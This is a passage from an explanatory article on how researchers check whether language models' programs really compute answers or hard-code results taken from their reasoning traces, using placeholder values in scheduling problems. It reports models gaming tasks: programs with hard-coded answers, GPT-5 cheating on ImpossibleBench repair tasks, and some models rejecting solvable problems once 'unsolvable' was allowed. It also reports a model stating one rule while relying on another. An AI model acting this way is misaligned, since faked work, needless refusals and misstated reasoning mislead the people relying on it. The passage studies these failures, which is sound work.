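The numbers in the placeholders are shuffled, so T1 is not necessarily the earliest time. The model can still write a program, because it knows which times start and end each meeting:

```python
def minutes(name):
    hour, minute = VALUES[name].split(":")
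    return 60 * int(hour) + int(minute)

busy = [("T3", "T1"), ("T4", "T2")]
length = VALUES["D1"]

for start in range(minutes("T3"), minutes("T5") - length + 1):
    end = start + length
    if all(end <= minutes(a) or start >= minutes(b) for a, b in busy):
        print(VALUES["Day1"], f"{start // 60}:{start % 60:02d}")
        break
```

Before running the program, the researchers' software adds the values:

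```python
VALUES = {"Person1": "Judy", "Person2": "Nicole", "Day1": "Monday",
          "T1": "10:00", "T2": "16:30", "T3": "9:00",
          "T4": "14:00", "T5": "17:00", "D1": 30}
```

The program tries each starting minute from 9:00, finds that Nicole is busy until 10:00, and prints "Monday 10:00". The model never saw that time, so it could not have written it into the code. A tester can also change the values and rerun the program, the same check as changing a clue in the seating puzzle.

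Amonkar and colleagues tried this with Qwen and GPT-OSS on the meeting-scheduling and meeting-friends problems, in Python and Z3. This table compares all four changes. The results come from different sets of problems, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Change | Tokens spent on solving, per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against printing a worked-out answer | −23% | No clear change |
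| Warning against calculating in the trace | −15% | No clear change |
| Five problems in one prompt | −62% | −5.9 points |
| Placeholders | −97% | +2.6 points, within the margin of error |

Placeholders cut the average amount of solving in the trace from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. On the same problems, the two warnings cut it by 32% and 18%. Most programs, however, were already independent of the trace. Placeholders improved programs most clearly where hard-coding had been common. GPT-OSS's accuracy on the meeting-friends problems in Python rose from 66% to 82%. Placeholders fixed 28 of these problems, including 13 where the original program had taken some or all of its answer from the trace.

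GPT-OSS wrote 31% less reasoning, but Qwen wrote 54% more, and more than three times as much on meeting scheduling. In its longest traces, Qwen considered values it couldn't see, such as a meeting that ended at 24:00. This can make a program more robust, but the extra reasoning is wasted if no such value occurs.

Placeholders don't exclude every trivial program. For Judy and Nicole, a program could print `VALUES["T1"]`, the time when Nicole's first meeting ends. That answer happens to be right, but the program would fail if her next meeting began at 10:15. A model can still decide in its trace which friend to visit first. Running the program on several sets of values would expose many of these shortcuts.

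Someone also has to insert the placeholders, which was easy here because the problems came from templates. In an ordinary email about a meeting, a person or another model would have to find every relevant value, and a mistake would make even a correct program return the wrong answer.

### When hiding the values is not enough

Placeholders work when a problem's values can be separated from its structure. A calendar has the same structure whether a meeting ends at 10:00 or 11:00. The answer depends on those times, but the model doesn't need to know them to write the program. Amonkar and colleagues did not try the method on their logic grids or blocks problems, where values and structure are harder to separate.

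In the seating puzzle, for example, replacing Ann, Bob and Cy with Person1, Person2 and Person3 hides nothing useful, because the clues still determine who sits where. The only value worth hiding is the number of the chair Cy can't have. But there are only three possible chairs, so a model could solve all three versions in its trace and write a program that looks up the right answer.

Nothing in the dog question is suitable to hide behind placeholders. The answer depends on what it means to be treated unfairly, and on why a dog might stop obeying when neither dog gets a treat. Replacing "dogs", "treat" and "unfairly" would remove the information the model needs to judge the argument, but if those words stayed, the model could answer in words and print the result as before.

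A better remedy for such questions may be to stop requiring a program. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence from Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that separates two groups of pictures. Reasoning in words worked better when the rule was conceptual, and programs worked better when it required exact calculation. Each approach often succeeded where the other failed. Because the puzzles are visual, the result may not carry over to exam questions in words.

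Even for planning problems, a program isn't always the best way to get a right answer. *Natural Language Planning via Coding and Inference Scaling* (Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang, 2025) compared programs with plans written directly. Programs did better in many cases but not all, and DeepSeek-R1 used more than twice as many reasoning tokens to write Python as to write a plan. The researchers also inspected ten of o3-mini's Python programs that produced correct trip plans. Two had the plan hard-coded, so they added nothing to what a plan in words would have provided.

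Letting a model report that no suitable program exists might also reduce trivial programs, but none of these experiments measured this. The nearest evidence comes from *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 cheated far less on contradictory repair tasks once it could flag a task and stop. However, a model might use this option to avoid hard problems, much as some models began to reject solvable problems when "unsolvable" became an allowed answer. If a fact is missing or a phrase is unclear, a clarifying question would be more useful than a program or a refusal.

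Answers in words also have a drawback. According to the Bongard study, a model may state one rule but rely on another. For example, it might claim to separate spirals from other shapes while responding to some irrelevant feature of the pictures. If a program applies the rule, a reader can check that the rule produced the result. The program about the dogs doesn't allow this check, so an argument in words could replace it without losing anything.
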